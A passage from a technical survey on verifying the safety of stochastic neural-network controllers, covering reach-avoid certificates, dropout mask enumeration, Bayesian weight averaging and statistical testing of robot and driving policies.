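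The loop can also change the policy. Starting from poorly trained policies, Žikelić and colleagues found no certificate for any task when they kept the policies fixed. When they let the loop adjust the policy, it certified 96.7% on the linear system and 80.9% on collision avoidance but still failed on the pendulum. The guarantee then applies to the adjusted policy, which may differ from the one the engineer supplied.

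### Certificates on a logarithmic scale

A high required probability p makes V steep. If p is 0.999999 and the nearest unsafe state is half a metre from a starting state, V must rise from at most 1 to at least a million over that distance. Its Lipschitz constant is at least about 2 million per metre, so the grid must be correspondingly fine.

Badings, Koops and colleagues (2024), in *Policy Verification in Stochastic Dynamical Systems Using Logarithmic Neural Certificates*, train a network to represent L = ln V instead. L must be at most 0 on starting states and at least ln(1/(1−p)) on unsafe states, and outside the goal it must satisfy

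ln E[exp(L(x'))] ≤ L(x) − ε

wherever L(x) is below ln(1/(1−p)). In the same example, L has to climb by only 13.8, so its Lipschitz constant can be as low as 28 per metre. For the toy car, L(x) = 6(x² − 1) is 0 at 1 metre and 7.5 at 1.5 metres. The left side of the inequality is 3.75x² − 5.54, which is at least 0.10 below L(x) everywhere outside the goal. This proves a reach-avoid probability of 1 − e^(−7.5), or about 0.9994, for the same policy and wind that gave 0.912 with x⁶.

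For a given function, the logarithmic decrease condition is harder to satisfy than the ordinary one, because ln E[exp(L)] is never smaller than E[L]. Badings and colleagues call it "easier", which seems to be a slip, since they then say that the smaller threshold outweighs the effect.

The grid check also benefits, because moving a distance τ from a grid point changes L(x') by at most τK and so multiplies V(x') by at most e^(τK). The margin is therefore proportional to V. Badings and colleagues give an example with p = 0.9999 and L = 5, so V is about 148. With K = 20 and a spacing of 0.001, the new check requires the average of V at the next step to be below 145.5. The old check requires it to be below −51.6, which is impossible because V is non-negative. To reach 145.5, the old check would need a grid more than 60 times finer along each axis.

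They also tighten the Lipschitz constants of the networks. The usual bound multiplies one norm per layer, as if the worst input to each layer could always occur. They instead weight the units in each layer by their effect on the output and treat a ReLU as half identity and half absolute value, which reduces the bound for a small example network from 10 to 4.

The table gives the highest probability for which at least eight of ten training runs succeeded, with each run limited to 30 minutes, and the average runtime. For the older method, Badings and colleagues used their own implementation of the approach by Žikelić and colleagues.

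| Task | State variables | Older method | Logarithmic certificate, tighter constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear system | 2 | 0.999 (699 s) | 0.999999 (42 s) |
| Linear system, harder layout | 2 | none | 0.999999 (175 s) |
| Pendulum | 2 | 0.8 (721 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Collision avoidance | 2 | 0.8 (252 s) | 0.999999 (137 s) |
| Triple integrator | 3 | none at 0.9 or above | 0.999999 (454 s) |
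| Planar robot | 3 | none | 0.9999 (400 s) |

With four state variables, the method certified a probability of 0.9999 within 90 minutes, but only in five of ten runs. The certificate removes the need to analyze each time step separately, but the grid still grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

### When the policy samples its action

The policies in these experiments are deterministic, and all the noise comes from the environment. If the policy samples its action, only the average changes. For a Gaussian policy, it becomes

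E[V(x')] = E over z and v of V(f(x, μ(x) + σ(x)·z, v))

and for a softmax policy it is the sum over actions a of π(x, a) · E over v of V(f(x, a, v)). The proof needs no change as long as the controller draws new noise at every step.

The grid check needs a new margin. If σ depends on the state, the command can change by L_μ + |z|·L_σ per unit of distance, where L_μ and L_σ are the Lipschitz constants of the mean and the standard deviation. For a scalar command, |z| averages 0.80, so the ordinary check can replace L_π with L_μ + 0.80·L_σ. The logarithmic check uses the worst case inside the exponential, so |z| must be bounded, for example by truncating the action noise. Softmax policies suit the logarithmic check. If no score changes by more than δ between a grid point and its neighbourhood, no action probability changes by more than a factor of e^(2δ), which adds only 2δ to the margin.

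Žikelić and colleagues define V on a bounded set of states and assume the system never leaves it, but unclipped Gaussian actions can push the state out of any bounded set. Cao, Wang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Comparative Analysis of Barrier-like Function Methods for Reach-Avoid Verification* that the theorem then fails. They repair it by also requiring V ≥ 1/(1−p) outside the set, which counts leaving the set as a failure.

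The closest published case of a random action comes from sensor noise. *Unifying Qualitative and Quantitative Safety Verification of DNN-Controlled Systems* (Zhi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) verifies controllers that compute π(x + δ), where δ is a new random measurement error at every step. The network is fixed, but the error makes its action random even when the true state is known. The certificate B is non-negative, at least 1 on unsafe states, and never increases on average from a safe state. These conditions prove that a run from x₀ stays safe forever with probability at least 1 − B(x₀).

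When that bound is useless, a weaker condition lets B rise by up to c per step on average. If B is at least λ on unsafe states, the run is safe for T steps with probability at least 1 − (B(x₀) + cT)/λ. For the toy car starting in the centre with B = x², c is 0.05 and λ is 2.25, so this lower bound on the probability of safety falls to zero after 45 steps, although the true probability of failure over those steps is less than one in a million.

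### The cost of averaging over noise

V is a neural network, so its average has no closed form. All three groups bound it by splitting the range of the noise into cells:

E[V(x')] ≤ Σ (probability of the cell) × (largest V that noise in the cell can lead to)

Interval propagation gives the largest value. The formula printed by Zhi and colleagues multiplies by the volume of the largest cell instead of a probability, so the bound is valid only if the noise density never exceeds 1.

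For the toy car at x = 1 with V = exp(6(x² − 1)), the action noise and the wind add up to a single Gaussian with a standard deviation of 0.224. We split it into eight cells of one standard deviation each, from −4 to 4, plus two tails, and cap V at its unsafe threshold of 1,808. This gives an upper bound of 0.79 on the average of V after one step. The exact average is 0.17, but the bound is still below V(1) = 1, so ten cells are enough to show that V falls on average at this point. Almost half of the bound comes from the cell between 3 and 4 standard deviations, which has a probability of only 0.0013. At high values of p, most of the effort therefore has to go into the tails.

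The two kinds of noise usually cannot be summed into a single variable, so each needs its own axis. With 20 cells per axis, one-dimensional wind needs 20 evaluations per grid point. One dimension of action noise raises this to 400, and two raise it to 8,000. A GPU can handle this many evaluations for systems with two or three state variables. For a BNN controller with 97 random weights, even two cells per weight give about 1.6 × 10²⁹ combinations per grid point.

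The command, however, is often only one or two numbers, so the verifier can first bound its distribution and then average V over it. If only the output layer is random and its weights are independent Gaussians, the command at a given state is exactly Gaussian. Its variance is the offset's variance plus the sum, over the hidden units, of each unit's squared output times the variance of its weight. A network with 16 hidden units and 17 random output-layer weights, including the offset, therefore needs one noise axis instead of 17.

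With random weights in all layers, the distribution of the command has no such formula. The verifier can cover the posterior with boxes, propagate each box to a range of commands, and multiply the box's mass by the largest V in that range. Weights outside the boxes could lead to any state, so their mass m can add as much as m/(1−p) to the bound. At a state where V is 1, the condition fails if m is 1−p or more. To prove a reach-avoid probability of 0.99, the boxes must therefore hold more than 99% of the posterior. For 97 weights, a single box with a radius of 4σ holds 99.4% of the posterior, but its range of commands may be too wide to be useful, and splitting it along many weights brings back the exponential growth. A controller that rejects weight draws outside the boxes has no uncovered mass.

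### One draw for the whole run

As with the backward recursion, averaging over the weights at each step is wrong if the controller draws them once per run. Suppose the loop is x' = c·x, where c is 1.2 or 0.2 with equal probability, and the car again has to get from 1 metre to within 0.5 metres. If c is redrawn at every step, the average of x² falls by 26% per step, so V = x² proves a reach-avoid probability of at least 0.556. The true probability is 0.875, since the car fails only if the first three draws are all 1.2. If c is drawn once per run, the probability is 0.5, which is below the certified bound.

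The solution is again to bound each region of weights separately and average the bounds, weighted by posterior mass. Each region needs its own function V whose average over the environmental noise falls for every weight vector in the region. In the example, c = 0.2 has a certificate for any probability below 1 and c = 1.2 has none, so the averaged bound can get arbitrarily close to 0.5.

Each region also needs its own training loop. A typical runtime for two state variables is 100 seconds, and at that rate 5,000 regions would take almost six days on one machine. A single V for the whole safe set would avoid this, but it may not exist, just as a single invariant may not.

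### Tighter conditions

The four conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a policy can meet its specification even if no such V exists. Cao and colleagues compare several alternatives. An older approach uses one function to bound the probability of ever leaving the safe set and another to show that a run staying inside it reaches the goal. This approach is the most restrictive because it requires a positive probability of staying safe forever, so it cannot be used for a Gaussian policy on a bounded road.

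A weaker requirement uses a function h that is at least p on starting states, at most 0 on unsafe states and at most 1 in the goal. At every safe state outside the goal, it must satisfy

h(x) ≤ λ·E[h(x')]

for some λ below 1. It needs no bounded set that the system never leaves. For a single starting state, a suitable h exists for every p below the true reach-avoid probability, so the condition itself causes no looseness. Whether one h always works for a whole set of starting states is an open question. Cao and colleagues also show that every V that meets the four conditions yields a function h = 1 − (1−p)·V that meets a version of this requirement restricted to states where h ≥ 0. That version still assumes a bounded set that the system never leaves, but it can succeed where the four conditions fail.

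In their experiments on a linear system adapted from Žikelić and colleagues, with p = 0.8 and two hidden layers of four units each, the search found no V that met the four conditions, but it found an h for both versions of the weaker requirement. With eight units per layer, it found certificates of all three kinds. A restrictive condition can thus make a certificate harder to find with a small network, although a larger network may compensate.

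The search method can also be the obstacle. On two other systems with polynomial equations, the neural search failed for every condition that Cao and colleagues tried, while convex optimisation over polynomial functions found certificates for the weaker requirement within seconds. Convex optimisation of this kind does not apply directly to a ReLU policy, because the closed loop is not polynomial.

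## Dropout at run time: verifying a controller over its masks

Checking an expected decrease over Gaussian noise or weights means bounding an integral. With dropout, the expectation is a finite sum over masks, whose probabilities the designer sets. This makes a dropout controller easier to verify in some respects than one with Gaussian weights, although the number of masks doubles with each unit that can be dropped.

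### Masks as draws from a posterior

Gal and Ghahramani (2015) justify Monte Carlo dropout in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation* by giving dropout a Bayesian interpretation. They write a layer's weights as W = M·diag(z), where M holds the trained weights and each entry of z is independently 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. A zero in z removes one column of M, which has the same effect as switching off the unit that feeds it. They show that ordinary dropout training approximately minimises the divergence between this distribution over W and the posterior of a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks several random functions.

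The main criticism is that the spread of the masks does not shrink as data accumulates. Suppose the toy car's controller is u = −0.5·z·x, where z is 1 with probability 0.9 and 0 otherwise. At x = 1 the command has a standard deviation of 0.15, whether the controller was trained on a hundred examples or a million, as long as the trained weight stays at 0.5. The standard deviation of an exact posterior typically falls tenfold when the data grows a hundredfold. In *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Osband, Aslanides and Cassirer (2018) prove that duplicating every training example leaves the dropout distribution unchanged, though they call the lemma "somewhat contrived". It also assumes a fixed penalty on the weights, whereas the penalty in Gal and Ghahramani's objective shrinks as the data set grows, so duplicates could change their trained weights, though not the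 dropout rate, which the engineer sets.

The dropout rate can instead be learned. In *Concrete Dropout* (2017), the learned rates for a classifier of handwritten digits fell as the training set grew, reaching zero in the first two layers but changing little in the third hidden layer and the output layer. Michelmore and colleagues used this method for their simulated car, and the rates settled between 0.08 and 0.1. Osband and colleagues accept that learning the rate improves the approximation but note that it gives no guarantee on the remaining error. *Understanding Approximation for Bayesian Inference in Neural Networks* (2022) found that dropout's uncertainty estimates fell within a narrow range, which may be enough to rank inputs by uncertainty but not to measure how uncertain each one is.

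Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021), in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, object to the shape of dropout's distribution. In their regression example with ten weights, dropout puts all its probability on 1,024 separate functions, none of which is the true one, whereas a Gaussian approximation gives the true function a positive density.

This criticism doesn't undermine a proof about what the controller does. The program switches units off with the stated probabilities, so a failure probability over the masks is correct whether or not the masks resemble a posterior. The criticism matters when an engineer uses the spread of outputs across masks as a measure of model uncertainty.

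### Acting on one pass, on an average, or on the full network

Gal and Ghahramani trained an agent to collect red circles and avoid green ones in a simulated two-dimensional world. For each action, the agent drew a new dropout mask and ran a single pass through the masked network. Its average reward passed 1 within 25 batches, compared with 175 for an agent that explored by occasionally choosing a random action. The dropout agent stopped improving after about 1,000 batches, which they attribute to its continued random moves. A verifier of such an agent has to consider every possible mask at every step.

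Other controllers average K passes. In *Evaluating Uncertainty Quantification in End-to-End Autonomous Driving Control* (2018), Michelmore, Kwiatkowska and Gal steered a simulated car with the mean of 128 passes, or with the most common of 200 steering classes. A desktop computer kept up with the simulator's six frames per second. In preliminary results, disagreement between the passes changed markedly up to five seconds before a crash.

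Amini, Soleimany and colleagues (2018), in *Spatial Uncertainty Sampling for End to End Control*, also use the mean, but blend it with a human driver's command:

u = (1 − σ)·u_network + σ·u_human

Here σ is a constant times the variance of the passes, and the formula does not cap it. With σ = 2, a network command of 0.1 to the right and a human command of 0.3 to the left produce 0.7 to the left, more than twice the driver's command. A verifier would have to include this case unless the designer caps σ at 1. Amini and colleagues compared the network's predictions with recorded driving, not with closed-loop behaviour.

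The command can also come from the full network, with the masks used only to estimate uncertainty. *Dropout Injection at Test Time for Post Hoc Uncertainty Quantification* (2023) describes adding dropout layers to a finished network and choosing the rate that best explains held-out data, so the network need not be trained with dropout. If the uncertainty estimate is only shown to an operator, the controller is deterministic and ordinary verifiers apply. If a high estimate triggers the brakes, the masks determine when the loop switches between the network and the braking controller. A proof of sure safety then needs a set of states that is invariant under both controllers, unless it can show when the switch occurs.

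### Three units and one threshold

Suppose the toy car is 1 metre to the right of the centre and there is no wind. Three units in the controller's first hidden layer each output 1 in this region, and each stays on with probability 0.9. Let s be the sum of their outputs after the mask. The second hidden layer has two ReLU units, A = max(0, 1.5 − s) and B = max(0, s − 1.5), and the command is

u = 0.6 − 0.4·A − 0.7·B

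The car becomes unsafe at 1.5 metres. Enumeration covers eight masks, which fall into four groups because only the number of active units matters.

| Units on | Masks | Probability | Command | Next position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1 | 0.729 | −0.45 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 3 | 0.243 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.027 | 0.40 | 1.40 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Every mask keeps the car below 1.5 metres, so this step is surely safe.

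A relaxation instead lets each mask entry take any value between 0 and 1, so a verifier can handle the masks like a box of weights. Now s can be anything between 0 and 3. At s = 1.5, both A and B are zero, the command is 0.6, and the car moves to 1.6 metres. The relaxation therefore fails to prove that a safe step is safe, because it includes masks in which units are half on. Its worst case is 0.2 metres beyond the true one.

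Splitting the box saves little work. Fixing one unit as on or off leaves s between 1 and 3 or between 0 and 2, and both ranges contain 1.5. Fixing two units settles the pieces where both are on or both are off, but s = 1.5 remains possible in the other two. Splitting those two again gives four single masks, so the proof needs six pieces, compared with eight for checking every mask. A mixed-integer solver can avoid the relaxation by treating each mask entry as an on-off variable, like those it uses for the ReLU units.

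The gap arises because the command first rises and then falls with s. If the masks act only on the last hidden layer, the command is linear in the mask entries, and the relaxation is exact at any given state. The largest rightward command comes from keeping every unit that pushes right and dropping every unit that pushes left. With 16 units, finding it takes one calculation instead of one for each of the 65,536 possible masks.

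Half-on patterns can matter, because the usual full network multiplies the weights of droppable units by p, which is the same as setting every mask entry to p. With p = 0.9, s is 2.7 and the next position is 0.76 metres. With p = 0.5, s would be 1.5, and the full network would steer the car off the safe part of the road even though every masked network is safe. A proof over the masks therefore doesn't cover the full network, but a proof over the relaxation does.

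### From one step to a whole run

If the car starts the step at 1.15 metres, the masks with one active unit take it to 1.55, so the step fails with probability 0.027. The relaxation can only report that failure is possible. Enumeration also gives exact averages for a supermartingale certificate. From 1 metre, the average of V = x² after one step is

0.729·0.55² + 0.243·1.25² + 0.027·1.40² + 0.001·1.00² ≈ 0.65

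so V falls on average from its current value of 1. This sum needs none of the cells that a verifier uses to average over Gaussian weights.

Because there are finitely many masks, a controller can be surely safe without rejecting any of them. If the controller redraws its mask at every step, one invariant has to work for all the masks in any order. For some systems, no such invariant exists. When 16 units make up a whole layer, a mask switches them all off with probability 10⁻¹⁶, and the later layers then receive the same input in every state, so the command is constant. The toy car stays safe under a constant command of zero, but an inverted pendulum that starts off balance generally doesn't. To prove sure safety for the pendulum, the designer would have to reject masks with too few active units or leave some units permanently on.

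With 16 units, a verifier can check each of the 65,536 masked networks as a deterministic network, but it has to repeat this for every cell of the state space. It can merge masks that differ only in units that output zero throughout a cell. If checking every mask takes too long, it can check masks in order of how many units they switch off and count the rest as failures. The number of units switched off follows a binomial distribution, so the probability of the unchecked masks is easy to compute. The table assumes that each unit stays on with probability 0.9.

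| Largest number of units off | Masks checked | Unchecked probability, one draw per run | Unchecked probability, 100 redraws |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 2,517 | 0.017 | 0.82 |
| 6 | 14,893 | 0.0005 | 0.05 |
| 8 | 39,203 | 0.000006 | 0.0006 |

If a controller draws one dropout mask and keeps it for the whole run, the most likely 4% of masks cover 98% of runs. A controller that redraws its mask at every step will eventually use rare masks, so the verifier has to check more than half of all masks to bring the probability of using an unchecked one within 100 steps below 0.001.

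Sampling masks scales to any number of units but gives weaker evidence. If a verifier proves that 1,000 randomly drawn masks are safe, then with 95% confidence the probability of drawing an unsafe mask is at most 0.003. Over 100 redraws, the probability of drawing at least one unsafe mask could still be as high as 0.26.

### Averaging K passes

Averaging K independent passes leaves the mean of the command unchanged and divides its standard deviation by √K. In the network with three units, the command from one pass has a mean of −0.26 and a standard deviation of 0.32. The standard deviation is 0.10 with ten passes and 0.03 with 128. From 1.15 metres, the probability that the car fails in one step is 0.027 with a single pass, about 0.0007 with the average of two, and about 2 × 10⁻¹¹ with the average of ten.

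If the safe commands form an interval and every masked command lies in it, the average of the masked commands does too, so a proof for single passes also covers the average. The proof does not cover the average when the safe commands form two separate ranges, as for the car that has to swerve left or right, because the average can fall between them.

Averaging can also make rare masks more dangerous. Suppose two units contribute large commands that nearly cancel, and a mask with probability 0.001 drops one of them. The command is then 9 to the right, compared with 0.3 to the left under the other masks. Dropout training discourages such reliance between units but does not rule it out. From 1 metre, a controller that uses one pass fails with probability 0.001. With ten passes, a single bad one makes the average 0.63 to the right, so the failure probability is about 0.01. If every step carried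 the same risk, the probability of failing within 100 steps would rise from about 0.10 to 0.63. Clipping each pass at the car's limit of 0.5 before averaging, rather than clipping only the average, would prevent this, because one bad pass in ten would then leave an average of 0.22 to the left.

A verifier can certify an average without enumerating combinations of masks by bounding the mean and range of the command and applying Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the probability that an average of independent, bounded draws is far from its mean. For ten passes from 1.15 metres, this bounds the probability of failure in one step by 0.00004. That is about two million times the true value, but the only enumeration needed is for the mean and range. A designer can also draw K masks before deployment and use the same ones at every step, which makes the average one larger deterministic network.

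### What has been verified

Berrada, Dathathri and colleagues (2021), in *Make Sure You're Unsure*, verify dropout networks, but only as image classifiers. They bound the network's softmax output, averaged over all masks, for all small changes to the input image. Their method assigns a penalty function to each layer so the verifier can maximise over one layer at a time, and any choice of penalties gives a valid upper bound. With linear penalties, a hidden layer's random weights enter the calculation only through their means. The method requires random weights with bounded ranges, which dropout provides, but they had to cut Gaussian posteriors off at three standard deviations.

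The test was whether a classifier can recognise unfamiliar images by its low confidence. The measure, AUC, is the probability that the classifier is more confident about a familiar image than about an unfamiliar one, so guessing scores 50%. Ordinary bound propagation guaranteed 0% for every dropout network. The new method guaranteed 29.5% for the largest network when each pixel could change by at most 0.001. An attack that searched for the worst changes lowered the AUC only to 67.4%, so the true worst case lies between 29.5% and 67.4%. The guarantee is still worse than guessing, even though only one layer of 128 units had dropout.

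A bound on the average output is relevant to controllers that average many passes. It gives little assurance about a controller that acts on one pass, because a few masks can produce unsafe commands while the average stays safe. Neither Berrada and colleagues nor any of the control studies above proves that a closed loop is safe over its dropout masks. Enumeration, grouping and exact averages should be usable with the invariants, backward recursions and supermartingale certificates built for other random controllers, but no experiment in these works shows how large a dropout controller such a proof could handle.

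## Estimating safety from sampled runs

An engineer who cannot enumerate a controller's masks or integrate over its weights can still run the system many times and count the unsafe runs. Statistical verification uses this count to estimate the safety probability with a stated error and confidence. It only requires running the system, so it applies to camera-based networks and driving simulators that no solver could handle.

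### How many runs an estimate needs

Each run has to draw everything random as the deployed system would. This includes the starting state, the environmental noise and any sampled actions. If the deployed controller draws its weights or dropout mask once per run, the test must do so too, and if it redraws them at every step, so must the test. A run scores 1 if it stays safe and 0 otherwise. Let η be the true safety probability and η̂ the average score over n independent runs. Hoeffding's inequality then gives

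Pr[ |η̂ − η| > θ ] ≤ 2·exp(−2nθ²)

Setting the right side equal to γ, the accepted probability of a misleading sample, and solving for n gives the required number of runs:

n > ln(2/γ) / (2θ²)

For θ = γ = 0.01, this is 26,492 runs. Halving θ quadruples the number of runs, while dividing γ by ten adds only about 11,500. The number is the same whether the network has one random weight or a million.

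The formula works for any value of η, so it requires more runs than necessary when failures are rare. If a controller fails with probability p, then n runs are all safe with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With about 3/p runs, this probability falls to 0.05, so if every run is safe, we can rule out a failure probability of p or more with 95% confidence. The table compares this number with the number of runs Hoeffding's inequality requires for the same claim when no run fails.

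| Failure probability to rule out | Safe runs needed, exact | Safe runs needed, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 59 | 600 |
| 0.01 | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.001 | 2,995 | 1.5 million |
| 0.000001 | 3.0 million | 1.5 trillion |

When some runs fail, the Clopper–Pearson interval extends the exact calculation. Its lower limit is the success probability at which a result at least as good as the observed one would have a 5% chance. Vincent, Nishimura and colleagues (2024) tighten this limit slightly in *How Generalizable Is My Behavior Cloning Policy?* They tested a diffusion policy that pours ice from a red cup into a sink, after adding objects that were absent during training. The robot succeeded in 38 of 50 runs when none of the new objects was red, and in 4 of 50 when one was. Their method gives lower limits of 0.641 and 0.035, compared with 0.640 and 0.028 from Clopper–Pearson and 0.587 and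 zero from Hoeffding's inequality.

Vincent and colleagues' method adds a random number between 0 and 1 to the count of successes so that the limit is wrong exactly 5% of the time. Another engineer with the same 38 successes could therefore get any limit from 0.640 to 0.662.

### Stopping early

These bounds assume independent runs under constant conditions and a number of runs fixed in advance. Vincent and colleagues list practices that violate these assumptions, such as stopping once enough runs have succeeded or testing as the light changes at sunset.

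Extending a test after a failure makes an unsafe controller more likely to pass, even when done in good faith. Suppose an engineer plans 3 million runs to show with 95% confidence that a controller's failure probability is below one in a million, and one run fails. One failure in a planned 4.74 million runs would have given the same confidence, so the engineer adds 1.74 million runs and sees no more failures. A controller whose failure probability is exactly one in a million has a 5% chance of passing the original test and a 2.6% chance of passing only after the extension, so its total chance of passing is 7.6%.

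A sequential test lets the engineer check after every run whether to stop. Suppose the engineer wants to rule out a failure probability of 5% or more and expects about 1%. The test starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 0.99/0.95 after each safe run and by 0.01/0.05 after each failure, and stops when the score reaches 20. If the true failure probability is 5% or more, the score does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20.

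This is a one-sided form of Wald's sequential probability ratio test. If there are no failures, it stops after 73 runs, compared with 59 for the fixed plan. Unlike the fixed plan, it can continue after a failure, and each failure adds about 39 runs.

### A steering network in a driving simulator

The main application to a BNN controller is the steering network of Michelmore and colleagues. They modified NVIDIA's PilotNet and trained it in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, to steer from a single front camera. The network receives a 64 × 48 pixel grey image and chooses among steering classes, each 0.1 wide on a scale from −1 to 1. Only the last layers are random. Monte Carlo dropout applies masks to three layers. Variational inference and Hamiltonian Monte Carlo use random weights in four layers, which receive their inputs from earlier layers taken from the dropout network.

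Michelmore and colleagues estimate the probability that the car stays safe within the horizon. They also estimate real-time decision confidence, the probability that a network drawn from the posterior chooses an action within ε of the one the car takes. Estimating the safety probability requires simulated runs, while decision confidence requires only running sampled networks on the current image. Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of samples needed for each estimate.

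The car always takes the most likely steering class, so the weight samples are used to measure the network's confidence and affect the steering only through any sampling error in finding that class. The randomness in the safety probability comes from the simulated world, such as traffic and weather, so the estimate is not evidence about a car that steers with a single draw of the weights.

In the collision test, the car starts 40 metres from a stationary vehicle. Michelmore and colleagues first watched how uncertainty rose as the car approached, then set three levels of warning:

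- If confidence falls below 0.7, the car slows down and alerts the operator.
- If it falls below 0.6, the car brakes and asks the operator to take over.
- If confidence is at least 0.7 but mutual information exceeds 0.45, the car slows down. Mutual information is high when the sampled networks are individually confident but disagree with one another.

In conditions the car had not met in training, the warnings raised the estimated safety from 0.00 to 0.90, with a margin of 0.05 on each estimate. In conditions it had met, safety was 1.00 and the car never asked for help. A car that stops counts as safe, so the 0.90 does not measure how often the car gets past the obstacle.

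The warnings also make the car's behavior random again. Suppose the true confidence for an image is 0.62 and the program estimates it from 100 weight samples. The estimate falls below 0.6 about 30% of the time, so the car only sometimes brakes. For an error of at most 0.05 with 95% confidence, the formula gives 738 samples per image.

The choice of threshold also involves a tradeoff between missed crashes and false alarms. In the earlier study by Michelmore and colleagues, which used a different simulator, a threshold on mutual information detected 73% of crashes three seconds ahead and gave a false alarm in 28% of the cases without a crash.

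In the roundabout test, the car starts about 10 metres from the entrance and takes the first exit. All training data came from clear weather at noon, but the test varied the weather. Estimated safety was 0.766 for the network trained with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 0.91 for the one trained with variational inference. The dropout network was the only one with a perfect score in the training weather. Its estimated safety was 0.87 across conditions without rain and 0.58 with rain included. Since 0.58 is two thirds of 0.87, these numbers are consistent with a third of the runs having rain and nearly all of those failing. The average therefore depends on the share of test runs with rain.

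Michelmore and colleagues give margins of 0.05 but state neither γ nor the number of runs. By their formula, that margin would require 738 runs at 95% confidence and 1,060 at 99%. They suggest using low safety estimates to decide where to collect more training data, which needs less precision than certifying a car.

### Two kinds of 99% safety

When a controller draws its weights once per run, its average safety probability doesn't show how the risk is distributed across the drawn controllers. An estimate of 99% could mean that every drawn controller fails in 1% of its runs, or that 1% of them always fail and the rest never do. If every test run draws new weights, each run fails independently with probability 0.01 in both cases, so no number of such runs can distinguish them.

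Nested sampling can show whether the risk of failure is concentrated in a small share of the weight vectors. It draws m weight vectors from the posterior and runs the controller r times with each, using new noise and starting states for every run. Let F(w) be the failure probability of the controller with weights w. The probability that two runs with the same weights both fail is the average of F(w)² over the posterior. For the same average failure probability, this is much larger when the risk is concentrated.

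| Probability | Even risk | Concentrated risk |
|---|---|---|
| One run fails | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Two runs with the same weights both fail | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 100 runs with the same weights are all safe | 0.37 | 0.99 |

Ten thousand pairs of runs would contain about one double failure if the risk is even and about 100 if it is concentrated.

Whether risk is concentrated in a few weight samples or spread evenly across them matters most when a controller keeps its weights for a long time. Suppose a manufacturer draws weights once for each of 10,000 cars, and about 1% of all trips fail. If the risk is concentrated, about 100 cars fail on every trip, and a short test of each car before delivery would find them. If the risk is even, every car fails on about one trip in 100, and testing individual cars would not help.

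Nested runs are not independent, so the earlier formulas do not apply to the total number of runs. Suppose 1% of weight vectors always fail and the rest never do, and a tester draws 100 weight vectors and runs each 100 times. With probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37, none of the 100 controllers is bad and all 10,000 runs are safe. A tester who treats the runs as independent would then conclude with 95% confidence that the failure probability is below 0.0003, when it is 0.01.

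A valid analysis treats each drawn controller as one sample. Suppose the tester draws 300 controllers and each completes 100 safe runs. A controller that fails in at least 5% of runs would pass all 100 with probability at most 0.006. The tester can therefore state with 95% confidence that at most 1% of controllers in the distribution fail that often. This takes 30,000 runs, and a test that tolerates a few failures per controller would take more.

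When a robot's diffusion policy removes noise deterministically, as is common, its only source of randomness is the noise vector it starts from. Fixing that vector makes the policy a deterministic controller. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (Patil, Biza et al., 2026) tested 400 such controllers on a simulated block-picking task, running each from 50 starting states. Success rates ranged from about 5% to nearly 100%. If every controller had the ordinary policy's average success rate of 38.5%, chance alone would have spread the measured rates only from about 18% to 59%, so most of the range reflects real differences between vectors.

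On a physical robot, the ordinary policy, which draws a new vector at every action step, picked up the block in 80% of runs. One vector, held fixed throughout, succeeded in 49 of 50 runs, and another in only 2 of 50. The ordinary policy's success rate need not equal the average over fixed vectors, because it uses many vectors in each run. Patil and colleagues chose the best of six vectors from 25 runs each, then measured its success in new runs. The new runs matter because luck usually inflates the chosen vector's success rate in the selection runs.

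Training adds another level of variation. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) compares robot policies trained with different random seeds and describes Diffusion Policy as the least repeatable. With 100 demonstrations, one training seed gave 6 successes in 10 runs, while another gave none in 10 and none in a repeat. An estimate from a single trained network is therefore weak evidence of how another network trained by the same procedure would perform.

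### Testing robot policies that sample their actions

Tests on physical robots usually have 10 to 60 runs, because someone has to reset the scene between runs. Since 2024, much of the statistical work on generative robot policies has tried to extract more information from these small samples.

*Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock et al., 2025) compares two policies with STEP, a sequential test that lets the tester stop before a preset maximum number of runs. In simulations, repeating an ordinary test after every run gave false positives more often than the intended 5%, while STEP did not. For two versions of a towel-folding policy with success rates of 56% and 92% over 50 runs each, the sequential tests would have reached a decision after 17 to 23 runs per version. But a comparison of two policies that put a carrot on a plate, with success rates of 68% and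 76%, was still undecided after 100 runs each. If those were the true rates, the test would need a maximum set at about 500 runs.

Counting only success or failure also wastes information. Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, give each run a score between 0 and 1 and update a running total X after each pair of runs:

Xₙ = Xₙ₋₁ · (1 + ξ·(r₁ − r₀))

Here r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old policies, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen from earlier results. If the new policy is no better, X does not grow on average, so by Ville's inequality the probability that it ever reaches 20 is again at most 5%. Suppose both policies fail, but the new one scores 0.75 and the old one 0.25. With ξ = 0.5, each such pair multiplies X by 1.25, so 14 pairs are enough for a decision. These pairs would provide no evidence in a test that counts only successes. On existing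 evaluation data, this method, called N-SCORE, needed up to 70% fewer runs than tests with a fixed number of runs and up to 50% fewer than sequential tests of success alone.

Simulation can replace some of the physical runs. In *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025) run the policy in many simulated scenes and in a few of the same scenes in reality. They correct the simulated average by the average difference between the paired runs. If the policy averages 0.80 across the simulated scenes, and scores 0.10 lower in reality than in simulation on the paired scenes, the estimate is 0.70. The uncertainty depends mainly on how much the difference varies between scenes.

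A random policy makes pairing real and simulated runs harder, because it may draw different noise in each. Badithela and colleagues used the same random seed for both and averaged 20 simulated runs from nearby starting positions. The seed should still change from one pair to the next, or the result describes only one sequence of noise. The method saved more than 25% of physical runs for a diffusion policy, where real and simulated scores had a correlation of 0.72. It saved more than 20% for a larger pretrained policy, where the correlation was 0.59, and none where the correlation was −0.05.

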